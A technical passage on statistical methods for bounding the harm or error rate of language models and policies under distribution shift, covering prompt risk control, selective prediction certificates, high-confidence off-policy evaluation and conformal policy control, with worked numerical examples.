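Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to language models in *Prompt Risk Control*. They describe their method, first released in 2023, as the first to use such guarantees to choose prompts. The developer supplies candidate prompts, a loss such as a toxicity score, a limit α and a δ. The method runs the model with every prompt on the same validation questions, computes an upper bound on each prompt's risk, and returns the prompts whose bounds are below α. The guarantee covers all the returned prompts at once, so their bounds have to hold jointly. This can be done by giving each prompt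 an equal share of δ, for example. The developer can then pick the most helpful returned prompt.

The method uses Learn then Test to bound the average loss. Zollo and colleagues compared two versions of this bound on a coding task, in 100 trials of 500 problems each. The Hoeffding–Bentkus version was closer to the true error rate than the plain Hoeffding version.

An average can hide a few terrible answers, so the method can also bound other measures of risk. One is the loss at a chosen quantile. If toxicity at the 92.5% quantile is at most 0.05, then at least 92.5% of answers have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. Others are the average loss among the worst-served users and the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally the loss falls across the population. The method first computes an upper bound on the whole curve of quantiles, then uses that curve to bound each measure.

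Zollo and colleagues tested the quantile limit on 20 system prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model, using 3,500 validation questions and δ = 0.05. On separate test data, the prompt with the best helpfulness score exceeded the limit, while the most helpful prompt among those that passed stayed within it. Both prompts told the model to be a helpful chatbot and differed only in a sentence about its mission. When a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the model answered under one prompt and refused under the other. The result illustrates why average helpfulness is a poor guide to safety, but it doesn't measure how often the guarantee fails because it comes from a single selection.

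When deployment data differ from the validation data, the method starts with Park and colleagues' weight intervals. It takes the midpoint of each interval as the weight, applies rejection sampling, and computes an upper bound on the quantile curve of the cases it keeps. It then shifts the curve to allow for the error in the weights.

The experiment on shift used 40,000 scored examples from P, a collection of ordinary and harmful requests, and 38,961 unscored examples from Q, a set of questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The weight intervals and the curve could each fail with probability 0.05, for a total of 0.10. The target was the median toxicity of the answers under one prompt chosen beforehand.

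| | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Upper bound without weights | 0.00078 |
| Upper bound with weights | 0.01541 |
| Measured on held-out provocative questions | 0.00083 |

The unweighted bound was too low and the weighted one held, but this is weak evidence for the method. The unweighted bound missed by only about 6%, and the weighted bound was nearly 19 times the measured value. The median also doesn't reflect how toxic the worst half of the answers are, and those answers matter most in an attack. Because the experiment used only one prompt, it didn't test weighting together with selection among prompts. For a list of 20 prompts, the developer would have to divide the δ for the curve among them, which would make the bounds even looser.

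Later work on language models addresses other parts of the problem. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, among their tests of LR-QR, and report that LR-QR outperformed existing methods. CORA assigns weights by app, so a developer can also use coarse categories when the inputs, here phone screens, are too varied to weight individually.

### Why a minimum share of answers changes the problem

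*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) presents a method for controlling the risk of the answers a system gives when it can decline to answer. In simulations, the method controlled this risk with estimated weights under three kinds of covariate shift. It doesn't guarantee that the system will answer any particular share of questions.

*Certify or Refuse*, by Liu and colleagues, adds the promise that the system will answer at least a share β of the questions, while keeping the share of wrong answers at or below α. The two requirements conflict because a system that answers the easiest questions first must also answer harder ones to reach β, and it is more likely to get those wrong.

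Suppose the error limit α is 10%, and a system gets 2% of easy questions wrong, 10% of medium ones and 60% of hard ones. In testing, 50% of questions are easy, 30% medium and 20% hard. Each easy answer leaves some room under the limit, medium answers use none, and hard answers use it up quickly. The system can answer all the easy and medium questions, plus hard questions making up 8% of the total, so it answers 88% overall. If deployment has 20% easy, 30% medium and 50% hard questions, it can answer only 53%. It then cannot meet a requirement to answer at least 60% of questions, however much data is collected.

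Liu and colleagues call this largest possible share the *frontier*. The amount of data needed to certify a system depends on the distance s between the frontier and the minimum share. It also depends on κ, which is how far the error rate of the hardest questions within the frontier exceeds α. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the requirements are

labelled cases from P: β / (κs)²

unlabelled cases from Q: β / s².

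In the example, κ is 60% − 10% = 0.5. With a minimum share of 50% instead of 60%, s is about 0.032, and the formulas give roughly 2,000 labelled and 500 unlabelled cases. Halving the distance to the frontier would quadruple both numbers.

The data requirement splits in this way because the two promises need different information. The developer can find out how many deployment questions the system will answer by running it on unlabelled questions, but finding out how many answers are wrong takes labels, which exist only for P. The proof that both kinds of data are necessary compares pairs of situations that are hard to tell apart. In the first pair, the questions are identical, but the system makes slightly more mistakes in one situation than in the other on some of the questions it has to answer, and only labels can reveal the difference. In the second pair, the mistakes on any given question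 are the same, but slightly fewer deployment questions are easy in one situation than in the other, so labels from P don't help.

A procedure can certify systems with about this much data when the weights are known. When they are unknown, the method assumes that they are constant within each of a fixed number of cells.

### How the certificate works

The error limit applies to a ratio, wrong answers divided by all answers, which is awkward to bound. Liu and colleagues use an equivalent condition on a single average:

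E_P[ w S (L − α) ] ≤ 0,

where S is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it declines, and L is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. With α at 10%, each wrong answer adds 0.9 times its weight, each right answer subtracts 0.1 times its weight, and declined questions count for nothing. The developer computes an empirical Bernstein upper bound on this average and requires it to be below zero by a margin that covers the error in the weights.

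A separate lower bound on the share of deployment questions the system answers must also be high enough. This bound is computed from unlabelled deployment questions and uses no weights. The procedure runs both tests for each threshold on a list fixed in advance, dividing δ among all the tests and the estimation of the weights. If several thresholds pass both tests, it picks the one with the highest lower bound on the share answered. If none does, it does not certify the system.

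### The audit of 1,024 simulated settings

Liu and colleagues simulated settings with four strengths of shift, running at least 1,000 trials in each. Across these settings, the procedure certified 583 systems when the weights were known, but only 8 when they were estimated. It never issued a false certificate, but three comparison methods that don't guarantee both promises under shift often did. One of them, which uses the estimates without any margin, had a failure rate significantly above the permitted level in 662 settings. Weighted conformal prediction also significantly exceeded that level in all 40 settings where it issued certificates. It guarantees only average coverage, so this result doesn't contradict its guarantee, but it shows what can happen when a developer mistakes that guarantee for the stronger one.

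Eight settings are limited evidence that the version with estimated weights is reliable. In a further test, in a setting chosen so that this version could succeed, it issued 16,297 certificates, none of them false. That supports the proof where its assumptions hold. When Liu and colleagues deliberately made the weights within a cell rise and fall with the error rate, the procedure issued false certificates, and its output contained no warning.

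Estimating the weights also required much more data. In one setting, the version with known weights certified the system every time with 16,384 cases, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. The two versions also differ in some other details, so not all of this 64-fold gap is due to the weights. With about a million cases, the procedure always certified the system with 4 cells, did so 72% of the time with 8, and never did with 16 or more. Replacing the Bernstein test with a betting test helped only slightly, which suggests that a sharper bound on the errors would not solve the problem.

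### A refusal on real questions

The researchers then tried the procedure on real data. P was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and Q was NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. They set the error limit at 10% and the minimum share at 60%, and tested two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The procedure did not certify either model in any of the 1,000 runs for each.

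The procedure had not used the labels for the news questions, and those labels showed that it was right to refuse. Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions within the error limit, and DeepSeek about 21%. Even with a limit of 20%, DeepSeek could have answered only about 53% of them. A developer who used the estimates without a margin would have certified Llama in 99.9% of runs, with an actual error rate of 28%.

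The result is weaker evidence of how well the procedure distinguishes good systems from bad ones. With estimated weights, the procedure had failed to certify in 1,016 of the 1,024 simulated settings, including hundreds where the version with known weights could certify. It probably would not have certified any model on the news questions even if one had been good enough.

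## How do the bounds work when a new policy causes the shift?

In the examples so far, the cases changed but the model stayed the same. A shift can also happen when a developer replaces a model that takes actions, because the new model may act differently with the same users. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here P is the distribution of cases under the old policy, which produced the data, and Q is the distribution under the new policy.

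Suppose A and B in the running example are two kinds of reply instead of two groups of users. The old policy chose at random, giving a short answer (A) 90% of the time and detailed instructions (B) 10%. Short answers cause harm in 1% of cases and detailed instructions in 6%. The new policy will give detailed instructions 40% of the time. The weights are again 0.667 and 4, and the bounds computed from them still apply, but the developer now chooses the 40% instead of forecasting it.

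Most policies respond to the situation x. If π(a | x) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation x, the weight is

w = [ p(x) · π_new(a | x) · p(outcome | x, a) ] / [ p(x) · π_old(a | x) · p(outcome | x, a) ] = π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x).

The other factors cancel because the world hasn't changed, so the developer doesn't need to know them. Systems that choose actions at random often record the probability of each choice. For a language model, the developer can run the old and new models on an old reply and compute how likely each was to produce it. The weights are then exact, so the bounds don't need to allow for error in estimating them.

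The support condition now applies to actions. If the old policy had always given short answers, its data would contain no information about the harm caused by detailed instructions.

### Why long sequences are hard

Many policies make a series of choices, each of which affects the next situation. The probability of a whole sequence is a product of action probabilities and of the world's responses. The responses cancel again, which leaves a product of ratios:

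w = ( π_new(a₁ | x₁) / π_old(a₁ | x₁) ) × … × ( π_new(a_T | x_T) / π_old(a_T | x_T) ).

Suppose an old policy chooses between two actions 20 times by tossing a fair coin, and the new policy always takes one particular action at each step. A sequence that matches the new policy has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, and every other sequence has a weight of zero. Even a million recorded sequences have a 39% chance of containing no match.

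The second moment grows more slowly in the running example. If each conversation contains several replies and the policy chooses each one independently, the second moment doubles with every reply.

| Replies per conversation | Largest weight | Second moment | Effective size of 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | about 310 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 1,024 | about 10 |
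| 20 | about 1 trillion | about 1 million | 0.01 |

A single reply from a language model is already a long sequence, because the model produces it one *token*, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token's ratio had a second moment of only 1.05, the ratio for a reply of 200 independent tokens would have a second moment of about 17,000. The effective size of 10,000 replies would then be less than one.

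A developer can sometimes multiply fewer ratios. Harm in the third reply can't depend on later choices, so its weight needs only the first three ratios. In the running example, this weight has a second moment of 8, however long the conversation continues. This method, *per-decision importance sampling*, doesn't help when the harm becomes apparent only at the end.

### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

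*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well one policy would perform from data that other policies produced. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) added a confidence bound to such an estimate in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. They score each sequence by its *return*, the total reward scaled to between 0 and 1. Multiplying the return by the sequence's weight gives a weighted return X, whose mean is the new policy's expected return. The task is to find a lower bound on that mean.

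The ordinary bounds fail because the range of X is enormous. Thomas and colleagues therefore truncate each weighted return at a threshold c, so that Y = min(X, c), and apply the empirical Bernstein bound to the truncated values:

L = Ȳ − √( 2V̂ ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1),

where V̂ is now the sample variance of Y. The threshold c has replaced the largest possible weighted return, so the bound no longer depends on values that hardly ever occur.

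Like clipping, truncation can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a valid lower bound on the expected return. Actions that the new policy takes but the old one never took have the same effect, because the weighted mean leaves out their returns, which can't be negative.

A developer who wants to limit harm can again bound the harmless rate by giving harmless sequences a return of 1 and harmful ones a return of 0. Subtracting L from 1 then gives an upper bound on the harmful rate. If 5% of the new policy's sequences include an action the old policy never took, this upper bound in effect counts all of them as harmful.

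### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold widens the margin, and a low one removes too much of the return. The best value depends on the data, but the proof requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the returns used to compute the bound.

Thomas and colleagues use one-twentieth of the sequences to choose the threshold c. For each possible value, they predict the lower bound that the remaining sequences would give, and they pick the value with the highest prediction. They then compute the actual bound from those remaining sequences. They call this selection scheme ad hoc, but a poor choice of c only makes the bound looser.

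Their first test used a simplified version of *mountain car*, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. They recorded 100,000 sequences of up to 20 actions under a suboptimal policy and used them to evaluate a different policy. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, and the largest possible was about 2.5 billion.

| Method | 95% lower bound on the expected return |
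|---|---|
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein without truncation | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Since returns lie between 0 and 1, the last two bounds contain no information. They correspond to a largest possible value of about 1.5 billion rather than 2.5 billion, which makes no practical difference. Anderson's inequality uses the whole distribution of observed values, so it depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one. But it requires all the data to come from a single old policy, while the truncated bound can combine data from several. The best threshold in this test was about 100, far below the largest observed value.

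In the second test, the researchers fitted a simulator to real visitor data from a Fortune 50 company's website. At each of 20 steps, the policy chose one of two classes of advertisement and received a reward of 1 if the user clicked. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per sequence and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of about 12%.

With two million sequences from the old policy, the lower bound was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. With five million it was 0.0803, which guarantees about 5% more clicks. The researchers then deployed the new policy in the simulator, added a million sequences from it, and recomputed the bound. The paper gives the result as 0.81, probably a misprint for 0.081, since the true value was about 0.086. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22.

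Each of these three bounds may fail with probability 5%, so the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 15%. The site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could realistically collect millions of sequences, which few hospitals could do.

### From evaluation to improvement

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, also from 2015, Thomas and colleagues let an algorithm propose the new policy. The algorithm uses one-fifth of the data to find a candidate and the other four-fifths to test its safety once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found", as do the Seldonian algorithms that developed from this work.

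When data are scarce, the algorithm can keep its search from being too optimistic by mixing the proposed policy π with the initial policy π₀:

μ(a | x) = α π(a | x) + (1 − α) π₀(a | x).

It chooses α by *cross-validation*, which repeatedly fits on part of the training data and checks on the rest. Mixing also limits the weights. If α is 0.2 in the coin-toss example, the new policy makes its preferred choice 60% of the time instead of always. The largest weight over 20 choices falls from about a million to 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and the second moment falls to 2.2.

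On mountain car, the version with the truncated bound could certify an improvement from 900 sequences, or from 400 with cross-validation. In repeated use, versions based on the BCa bootstrap could do so with as few as 50, but their guarantee is only approximate. These experiments measured improvement against an estimate of the initial policy's performance, so the guarantee was relative to that estimate.

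### Repeated tests and an erratum

A developer can repeat the procedure, using each approved policy to collect more data. Thomas and colleagues call their repeated version *Daedalus*. Repeating can be more efficient than taking one large step because better policies produce more data about the actions that still better policies would take. With 200 mountain-car sequences, Daedalus reached an average return between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for the single-step algorithms based on Student's t and the bootstrap.

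The probability of approving an unacceptable policy is at most δ in each round, but these probabilities add up. The original paper gave 2δ as the limit for any number of rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected it to kδ for k rounds, or 1 if that is smaller. With δ = 0.05, the original limit after 20 rounds was 10%. The corrected limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

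The true probability may be lower. If the rounds were independent, it would be at most 64%, as in the earlier example of 20 models. Thomas notes that nobody has shown this smaller limit applies, because the rounds share training data. To keep the total within 5%, a developer who plans 20 rounds can use δ = 0.0025 in each. A developer with no fixed number of rounds can use δ/2 in the first, δ/6 in the second, δ/12 in the third and δ/(k(k + 1)) in round k, because these fractions never add up to more than δ.

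The experiments with repeated improvement used Daedalus2, a variant that keeps its old test data after approving a policy. Those data influenced which policy ran next and therefore which candidates the algorithm later proposed, so the proof no longer applies once the policy has changed. The researchers considered this effect small compared with the benefit of a growing test set. They found no wrongly approved policies in a small grid world or in advertising, and an error rate below 0.6% on mountain car. The advertising results come from only ten trials, so the absence of errors there is weak evidence.

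### Self-normalised weights

The bounds above start from the plain weighted mean because the self-normalised mean is harder to bound. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) derive a lower bound for the self-normalised mean when each case involves a single decision.

The bounds use an *Efron–Stein inequality*, which measures how much an estimate would change if the tester redrew one observation. The margin is wide when one heavily weighted case determines most of the estimate, because redrawing that case would change the estimate a lot, and narrow when the weight is spread evenly. Because the old policy's probabilities are known for every action, the tester can also calculate how the weights would vary in other samples, rather than relying only on the weights in this one.

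Kuzborskij and colleagues subtract a margin from the self-normalised mean, then multiply the result by a factor no greater than one to correct for the mean's bias. They then subtract an allowance for the random selection of situations. The method needs no upper limit on the weights and no truncation threshold.

### Bounds on variance and other features

A safety quantity need not be a mean. A patient's average blood sugar can be normal while individual readings swing between dangerous extremes, so a doctor may want to limit the variance under a new insulin policy. The variance of an outcome R under the new policy is

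Var_Q(R) = E_P[wR²] − ( E_P[wR] )².

The tester can use the old data to bound the mean in each term. If R is never negative, the tester can get an upper bound on the variance by taking an upper bound on the first mean and subtracting the square of a non-negative lower bound on the second. The tester assigns half of δ to each bound. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) study this problem in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*.

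The variance of the weighted outcomes, Var_P(wR), determines how precisely the developer can estimate the harm rate. In the running example, it is 0.099. Only the variance of harm under the new policy, which is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029, describes what will happen in deployment.

Reweighting also gives the whole distribution of outcomes, because the share of outcomes at or below any level y is itself a mean:

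Pr_Q(R ≤ y) = E_P[ w · 1(R ≤ y) ],

where 1(R ≤ y) is 1 if R is at most y and 0 otherwise. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) bound this share at several levels and divide δ among them. The share can't fall as y rises, so these bounds also limit it between the chosen levels. The resulting band gives bounds on the median, other quantiles, the variance and the average among the worst outcomes, all from one use of δ.

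One level is enough to bound a single quantile. Suppose "harm" in the running example means a loss above 10. The rejection-sampling bound implies, with 95% confidence, that at most 3.6% of deployment cases have a loss above 10, and therefore that the 96.4% quantile of the loss is at most 10.

### When each policy shapes the next one's data

When a developer improves a policy repeatedly, the first policy produces data, the developer uses the data to choose a second policy, and that policy determines what the next data contain. This is called *feedback covariate shift*.

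When earlier results influence later policies, the observations are no longer independent draws. A second problem arises if the developer picks the boldest policy that looks safe on the existing data, because this favours policies whose risk those data understate. Daedalus avoids the second problem by keeping test data separate and discarding them after each approved change. Later methods are designed to use all the calibration data from every round.

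These methods replace ordinary importance weights with *permutation weights*. Suppose an assistant has replied twice and is about to reply again. Its policy gave detailed instructions with probability 10% in the first round and 20% in the second, and will do so with probability 40% in the third. Imagine we know the three replies will include one set of detailed instructions and two short answers, but not their order, so three orders are possible.

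| Round with detailed instructions | Probability of that order |
|---|---|
| First | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048 |
| Second | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.108 |
| Third | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288 |

The chance that the next reply is the detailed one is 0.288 / 0.444, or 65%. This is its permutation weight, and the two short answers share the other 35%. With identical policies in all three rounds, each reply would have a weight of one-third. In general,

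pᵢ = ( total probability of all orders with case i last ) / ( total probability of all orders ).

If a single old policy produced all the earlier data, these weights reduce to self-normalised importance weights. With several policies, they also account for which policy could have produced each case. Calculating them exactly becomes impractical as the number of cases grows, because even 20 cases can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways.

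### Conformal policy control

*Conformal Policy Control* uses these weights to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. The developer needs an initial policy π₀ whose risk is already within the tolerance, and a new policy π_new trained in any way. The method caps the ratio between them at β:

π_β(a | x) is proportional to min( π_new(a | x), β π₀(a | x) ).

Increasing β moves the policy from nearly the safe one to nearly the new one. The method starts with the smallest β and raises it, stopping before the estimated risk, including a worst-case allowance for the next case, exceeds the tolerance. It has to start from the safe end because the risk may rise and fall as β increases.

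Suppose the tolerance in the running example is 2.5%. The old policy's harm rate is 1.5%, so it is safe, but the new policy's 3.0% is too high. With β = 2.5, the new policy's 60% for short answers stays under the cap, but the cap reduces its 40% for detailed instructions to 25%. Dividing both shares by their total of 85% gives 71% short answers and 29% detailed instructions, with an estimated harm rate of 2.47%. Counting the next case as harmful brings this to just under 2.5%, so β can be about 2.5.

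The developer can run the capped policy by rejection sampling. The new model proposes a reply, and the system always accepts short answers but accepts detailed instructions only 62.5% of the time. It keeps drawing replies until it accepts one. The cap lets the developer use a policy that would otherwise have failed a Seldonian safety test, and changing the tolerance requires no retraining.

The guarantee covers the average risk, not the risk with high probability. Student's t bound for the capped policy would be about 2.9%, too high for a safety test at 2.5%. Even the average may exceed the tolerance slightly. For losses between 0 and 1 and a tolerance α of at most one half, the result is

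average risk ≤ α + (1 − α) ε,

where ε limits how much β changes, on average and in relative terms, when the developer swaps one calibration case. With α = 2.5%, an ε of 0.001 allows an average risk of 2.6%, but an ε of 0.01 allows almost 3.5%.

The proof also requires exact permutation weights, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments, which approximated the weights by treating all the earlier cases as draws from one mixture of the past policies. The approximation is close in the three-reply example, where it gives the detailed reply a weight of 65.4%, compared with the exact 64.9%.

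### Aiming for high probability

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* aims for the stronger guarantee that, in each round, the chosen policy's risk exceeds the tolerance with probability at most δ. The developer supplies a finite list of candidate policies and a safe fallback policy.

The method approximates the permutation weights with the *Sinkhorn algorithm*. It makes a table with a row for each policy and a column for each case. Each entry is the probability that the policy gives to the action recorded in that case. The method then rescales the rows and columns in turn until every row and column adds up to 1. The last row contains the weights.

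In the three-reply example, the Sinkhorn weight for the detailed reply is 54%, well below the exact 65%. The gap narrows with more data. With ten earlier replies at 10% and ten at 20%, and four detailed replies among all 21, the four have a combined weight of 45%, compared with the exact 47%. In both cases the error gives too much weight to the less harmful kind of reply, which would make the estimated harm rate too low. The researchers found only small approximation errors in their own tests.

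To allow for sampling error, the method uses a *Gaussian multiplier bootstrap*:

1. For each candidate, it computes every case's contribution to the error in the estimated risk.
2. It multiplies each case's contribution by a random number from a normal distribution, using the same random number for all candidates, and adds up the results for each candidate.
3. It records the largest total among the candidates.
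4. It repeats this many times and uses the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded values as the margin.

A candidate is acceptable if its estimated risk plus the margin is within the tolerance. As in Learn then Test, the developer can choose any acceptable candidate. Candidates that behave alike have similar errors, so this margin is often smaller than one computed by dividing δ equally among all the candidates.

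This guarantee is only asymptotic. As the data grow, the probability of exceeding the tolerance approaches δ or less, provided that the policies eventually stabilize and always give every action some minimum probability. In the running example, which has one candidate and one old policy, the bound is about 3.5%, almost the same as the Student's t bound. It also has the same weakness in small samples that contain no harmful detailed replies. The guarantee applies to each round separately, so failures can still accumulate over many rounds.

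The paper also proves an upper limit on the variance of the permutation estimate that is no larger than the corresponding limit for the plain importance-weighted estimate. The proof assumes that the weights are no more unequal than the original probabilities, and it doesn't show that the variance itself is smaller. In the breast cancer experiment described below, the researchers measured a lower variance for the permutation estimate than for a self-normalised estimate.

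### How well do these methods control feedback?

*Conformal Policy Control* includes two main experiments with feedback. In the first, a learner repeatedly chose records to study from three datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The researchers marked unusual records as more likely to be infeasible and set a 20% limit on choosing infeasible ones. The method kept infeasible choices within the limit while the learner's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the limit.

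In the second, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles protein design. After each round, the researchers retrained it on the results of its own proposals. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon exceeded 80%. The method held this share near the chosen limit. Limits above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such limits make sense for failed laboratory designs, but a developer would set far lower ones for harm to users.

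The researchers tested the high-probability method on two tasks with feedback, repeating each 500 times. One task aimed to limit missed diagnoses of breast cancer to 4%, starting from 50 cases and adding 20 per round. The other aimed to limit the chance of choosing the worst investment to 10%, starting from 300 cases and adding 50 per round. The researchers report that, with δ = 0.1, the method controlled risk as intended in both tasks and had lower risk than the alternatives. Most alternatives aim only to control average risk, so a more cautious method should be expected to have lower risk.

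Both papers also tested question answering, but without feedback. They used MedLFQA, a collection of medical questions with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Another model split each answer into claims, and the methods removed claims whose confidence scores were below a threshold, to limit the share of remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this share. If an answer has one false claim with a score of 0.9 and two true ones with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.85 leaves only the false one.

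On these data, a relative of conformal policy control kept the average share of false claims at or below each of 20 limits ranging from 0.5% to 10%, and retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test. The bootstrap method, tested on 1,000 random splits with δ = 0.2, met its high-probability target and was less conservative than Learn then Test. The version that controls only the average did not reliably stay within the limit on individual splits. These results support the rules for choosing a threshold, but they don't test the weights because the policy never changed.

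Another test of the high-probability method did involve a changing language model. The researchers used SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety, and allowed the model to decline to answer. They set a target of at most 10% errors among the answered questions, with δ = 0.2, and report that the method met it across 200 calibration histories. The model changed through a fixed series of fine-tuned versions, and its earlier answers did not influence the later versions, so the experiment tests a shift between policies but not the feedback loop the method was designed for.

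## Which assumptions can be checked, and what happens when they fail?

Each bound is valid only under certain conditions, and the calculation gives the same number whether or not they hold. A developer can check some of these conditions with the labelled test data from P. Checking others requires unlabelled cases from Q, or labelled ones, which rarely exist before release.

| Condition | Can labelled data from P test it? | Can unlabelled data from Q test it? | Can labelled data from Q test it? |
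|---|---|---|---|
| Support | No | Yes, if new kinds of case are recognisable | Yes, and they also give the harm rate of the new cases |
| Stable conditionals | No | Only for changes in the inputs | Yes |
| Correct or bounded weights | No | Yes for groups and inputs; for labels, only if label shift holds | Yes |
| Independent held-out data | Partly, by looking for duplicates and repeated users | No | Partly, if the harm rate is unexpectedly high |
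| Valid inequality | Partly, by simulating samples | No | No |
| Correct measure of harm | Yes, if people judge a sample again | No | Yes, including for new kinds of harm |

Independence, the inequality and the measure of harm can all fail even without any shift. Suppose 500 users each supplied 20 of the 10,000 test cases. If harm has a correlation of 0.1 between cases from the same user, the variance of the weighted mean is about 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as for independent cases. The t bound should then be 3.9% instead of 3.5%. The developer can detect this problem if the test set includes user identifiers. The developer needs training records to check whether any test cases were also used in training.

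A faulty measure of harm can matter more. Suppose an automatic judge misses a third of the harmful outputs in both groups and never flags a harmless one. The 3.5% bound then covers only the harm the judge detects, and the bound on all harm is about 5.3%, above the 5% tolerance.

### When a group's harm rate changes

If group B's harm rate rises from 6% to 12% in deployment, the true harm rate becomes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 12% = 5.4%, which exceeds the tolerance. The test set does not reflect this change, so the t bound is still 3.5%, and more test data from P would only bring it closer to 3.0%.

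Unlabelled deployment cases help if the harm rate rose because the inputs changed. If group B started asking more medical questions, for example, a developer who records topics could see this and reweight by topic as well as group. But if the questions are the same and the model's medical advice has gone out of date, the unlabelled cases look the same as before. Ai and Ren (2024) make this distinction in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*. A tester can estimate the shift in inputs from the deployment inputs, but needs deployment labels to identify a change in outcomes given the inputs.

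We could detect a change this large with a modest number of labels. With 200 labelled deployment cases from group B, a test at the 5% level would detect a rise from 6% to 12% nearly nine times out of ten, if we treat the old 6% as exact.

### When a group is missing from the test set

Now suppose the harm rates stay the same, but 5% of deployment traffic comes from a third group, C, that has no test cases. The other 95% keeps its 60/40 mix. This breaks the support condition, and the weighted average just leaves group C out. If r is the harm rate in group C, the true rate is

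0.95 × 3.0% + 0.05 × r.

The overall harm rate could be anywhere from 2.85% to 7.85%, and it exceeds the 5% tolerance if r, the share of group C cases that are harmful, is above 43%. A developer who knows nothing about r has to count every case from group C as harmful, which makes the bound 0.95 × 3.5% + 5%, or about 8.3%. The model could then pass only if group C made up no more than about 1.5% of traffic.

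A developer can use unlabelled deployment data to bound the share of cases that come from unseen groups. If none of 10,000 deployment cases falls outside groups A and B, a Clopper–Pearson bound that uses half of δ puts the unseen share at no more than 0.04%. Counting that whole share as harmful adds only 0.04 percentage points to the bound on harm. For images or text, the developer first has to decide what counts as a new kind of case. The sample also can't reveal a group that starts using the model after the developer collects it.

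### Allowing for limited change

A developer who doubts that the conditionals are stable can assume that they change only a little. Ai and Ren first reweight the data for the shift in inputs. They then allow for the worst change in the outcomes given each input, up to a limit ρ on an *f-divergence*. This is a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are:

D(Q‖P) = E_P[ f( q/p ) ],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x ln x gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The limit applies to the distribution of outcomes for each input separately, and there is no limit on the shift in inputs, except that the support condition must hold.

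Ai and Ren developed the method for prediction sets, but the same argument works for a harm rate. If a group has harm rate r under P, its harm rate r′ under Q must satisfy

r′ ln( r′/r ) + (1 − r′) ln( (1 − r′)/(1 − r) ) ≤ ρ.

Let W(r) be the largest r′ that meets this condition. W is concave, so the average of W over the groups is at most W of their average harm rate. W also increases with r, so the developer can compute the usual reweighted upper bound U and report W(U) instead. W(U) is a valid bound with probability at least 1 − δ if U is and if ρ is large enough.

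The table applies this to the 3.5% bound in the running example.

| Limit ρ | Highest possible rate in group A | Highest possible rate in group B | Bound on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6% | 3.5% |
| 0.003 | 1.9% | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.025 | 3.9% | 12% | 8.3% |

ρ has to be about 0.025 to cover a doubling in group B. The bound is then 8.3%, well above the actual 5.4%, mainly because the same ρ allows group A's harm rate to almost quadruple.

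A limit on the ratio would give a tighter bound here. If the developer assumes no group's harm rate more than doubles, the bound is 2 × 3.5% = 7.0%. Ai and Ren note that limits on every ratio can be too conservative in other problems, because they must cover the largest change even if it affects very few outcomes. An f-divergence instead limits the change on average over outcomes.

For prediction sets, the method raises the target coverage. To keep 90% coverage with ρ = 0.01, it calibrates the sets to cover about 93.7% of the reweighted data. The guarantee applies to average coverage and weakens if the input weights contain errors.

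Ai and Ren tested the method in a simulation with 50 input features and a true divergence of 0.01. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both fell short of the 90% coverage target. A method that guards against the worst joint shift in inputs and outcomes often returned infinitely long intervals. Ai and Ren's method came very close to 90% when they set ρ to the true divergence, and stayed reasonably close when they set it higher.

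The same pattern appeared in real census data, where income predictions were calibrated on people in New York and applied in South Dakota, with a target of 80% coverage. Weighting for the differences in inputs improved coverage but left it below 80%, so the relation between inputs and income had probably changed too, although errors in the estimated weights could also have contributed. Adding the allowance for changed outcomes brought coverage to about 80% or more for a wide range of ρ.

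### Who decides how much change to allow?

The user has to supply ρ, because the test data from P fit every value equally well. Ai and Ren suggest that users rely on knowledge of the application where they have it. For example, a developer with several years of labelled data could measure how much each group's harm rate has changed from year to year. Those measurements are evidence about the future only if the causes of change stay similar, so they wouldn't cover a new way of getting round the model's refusals.

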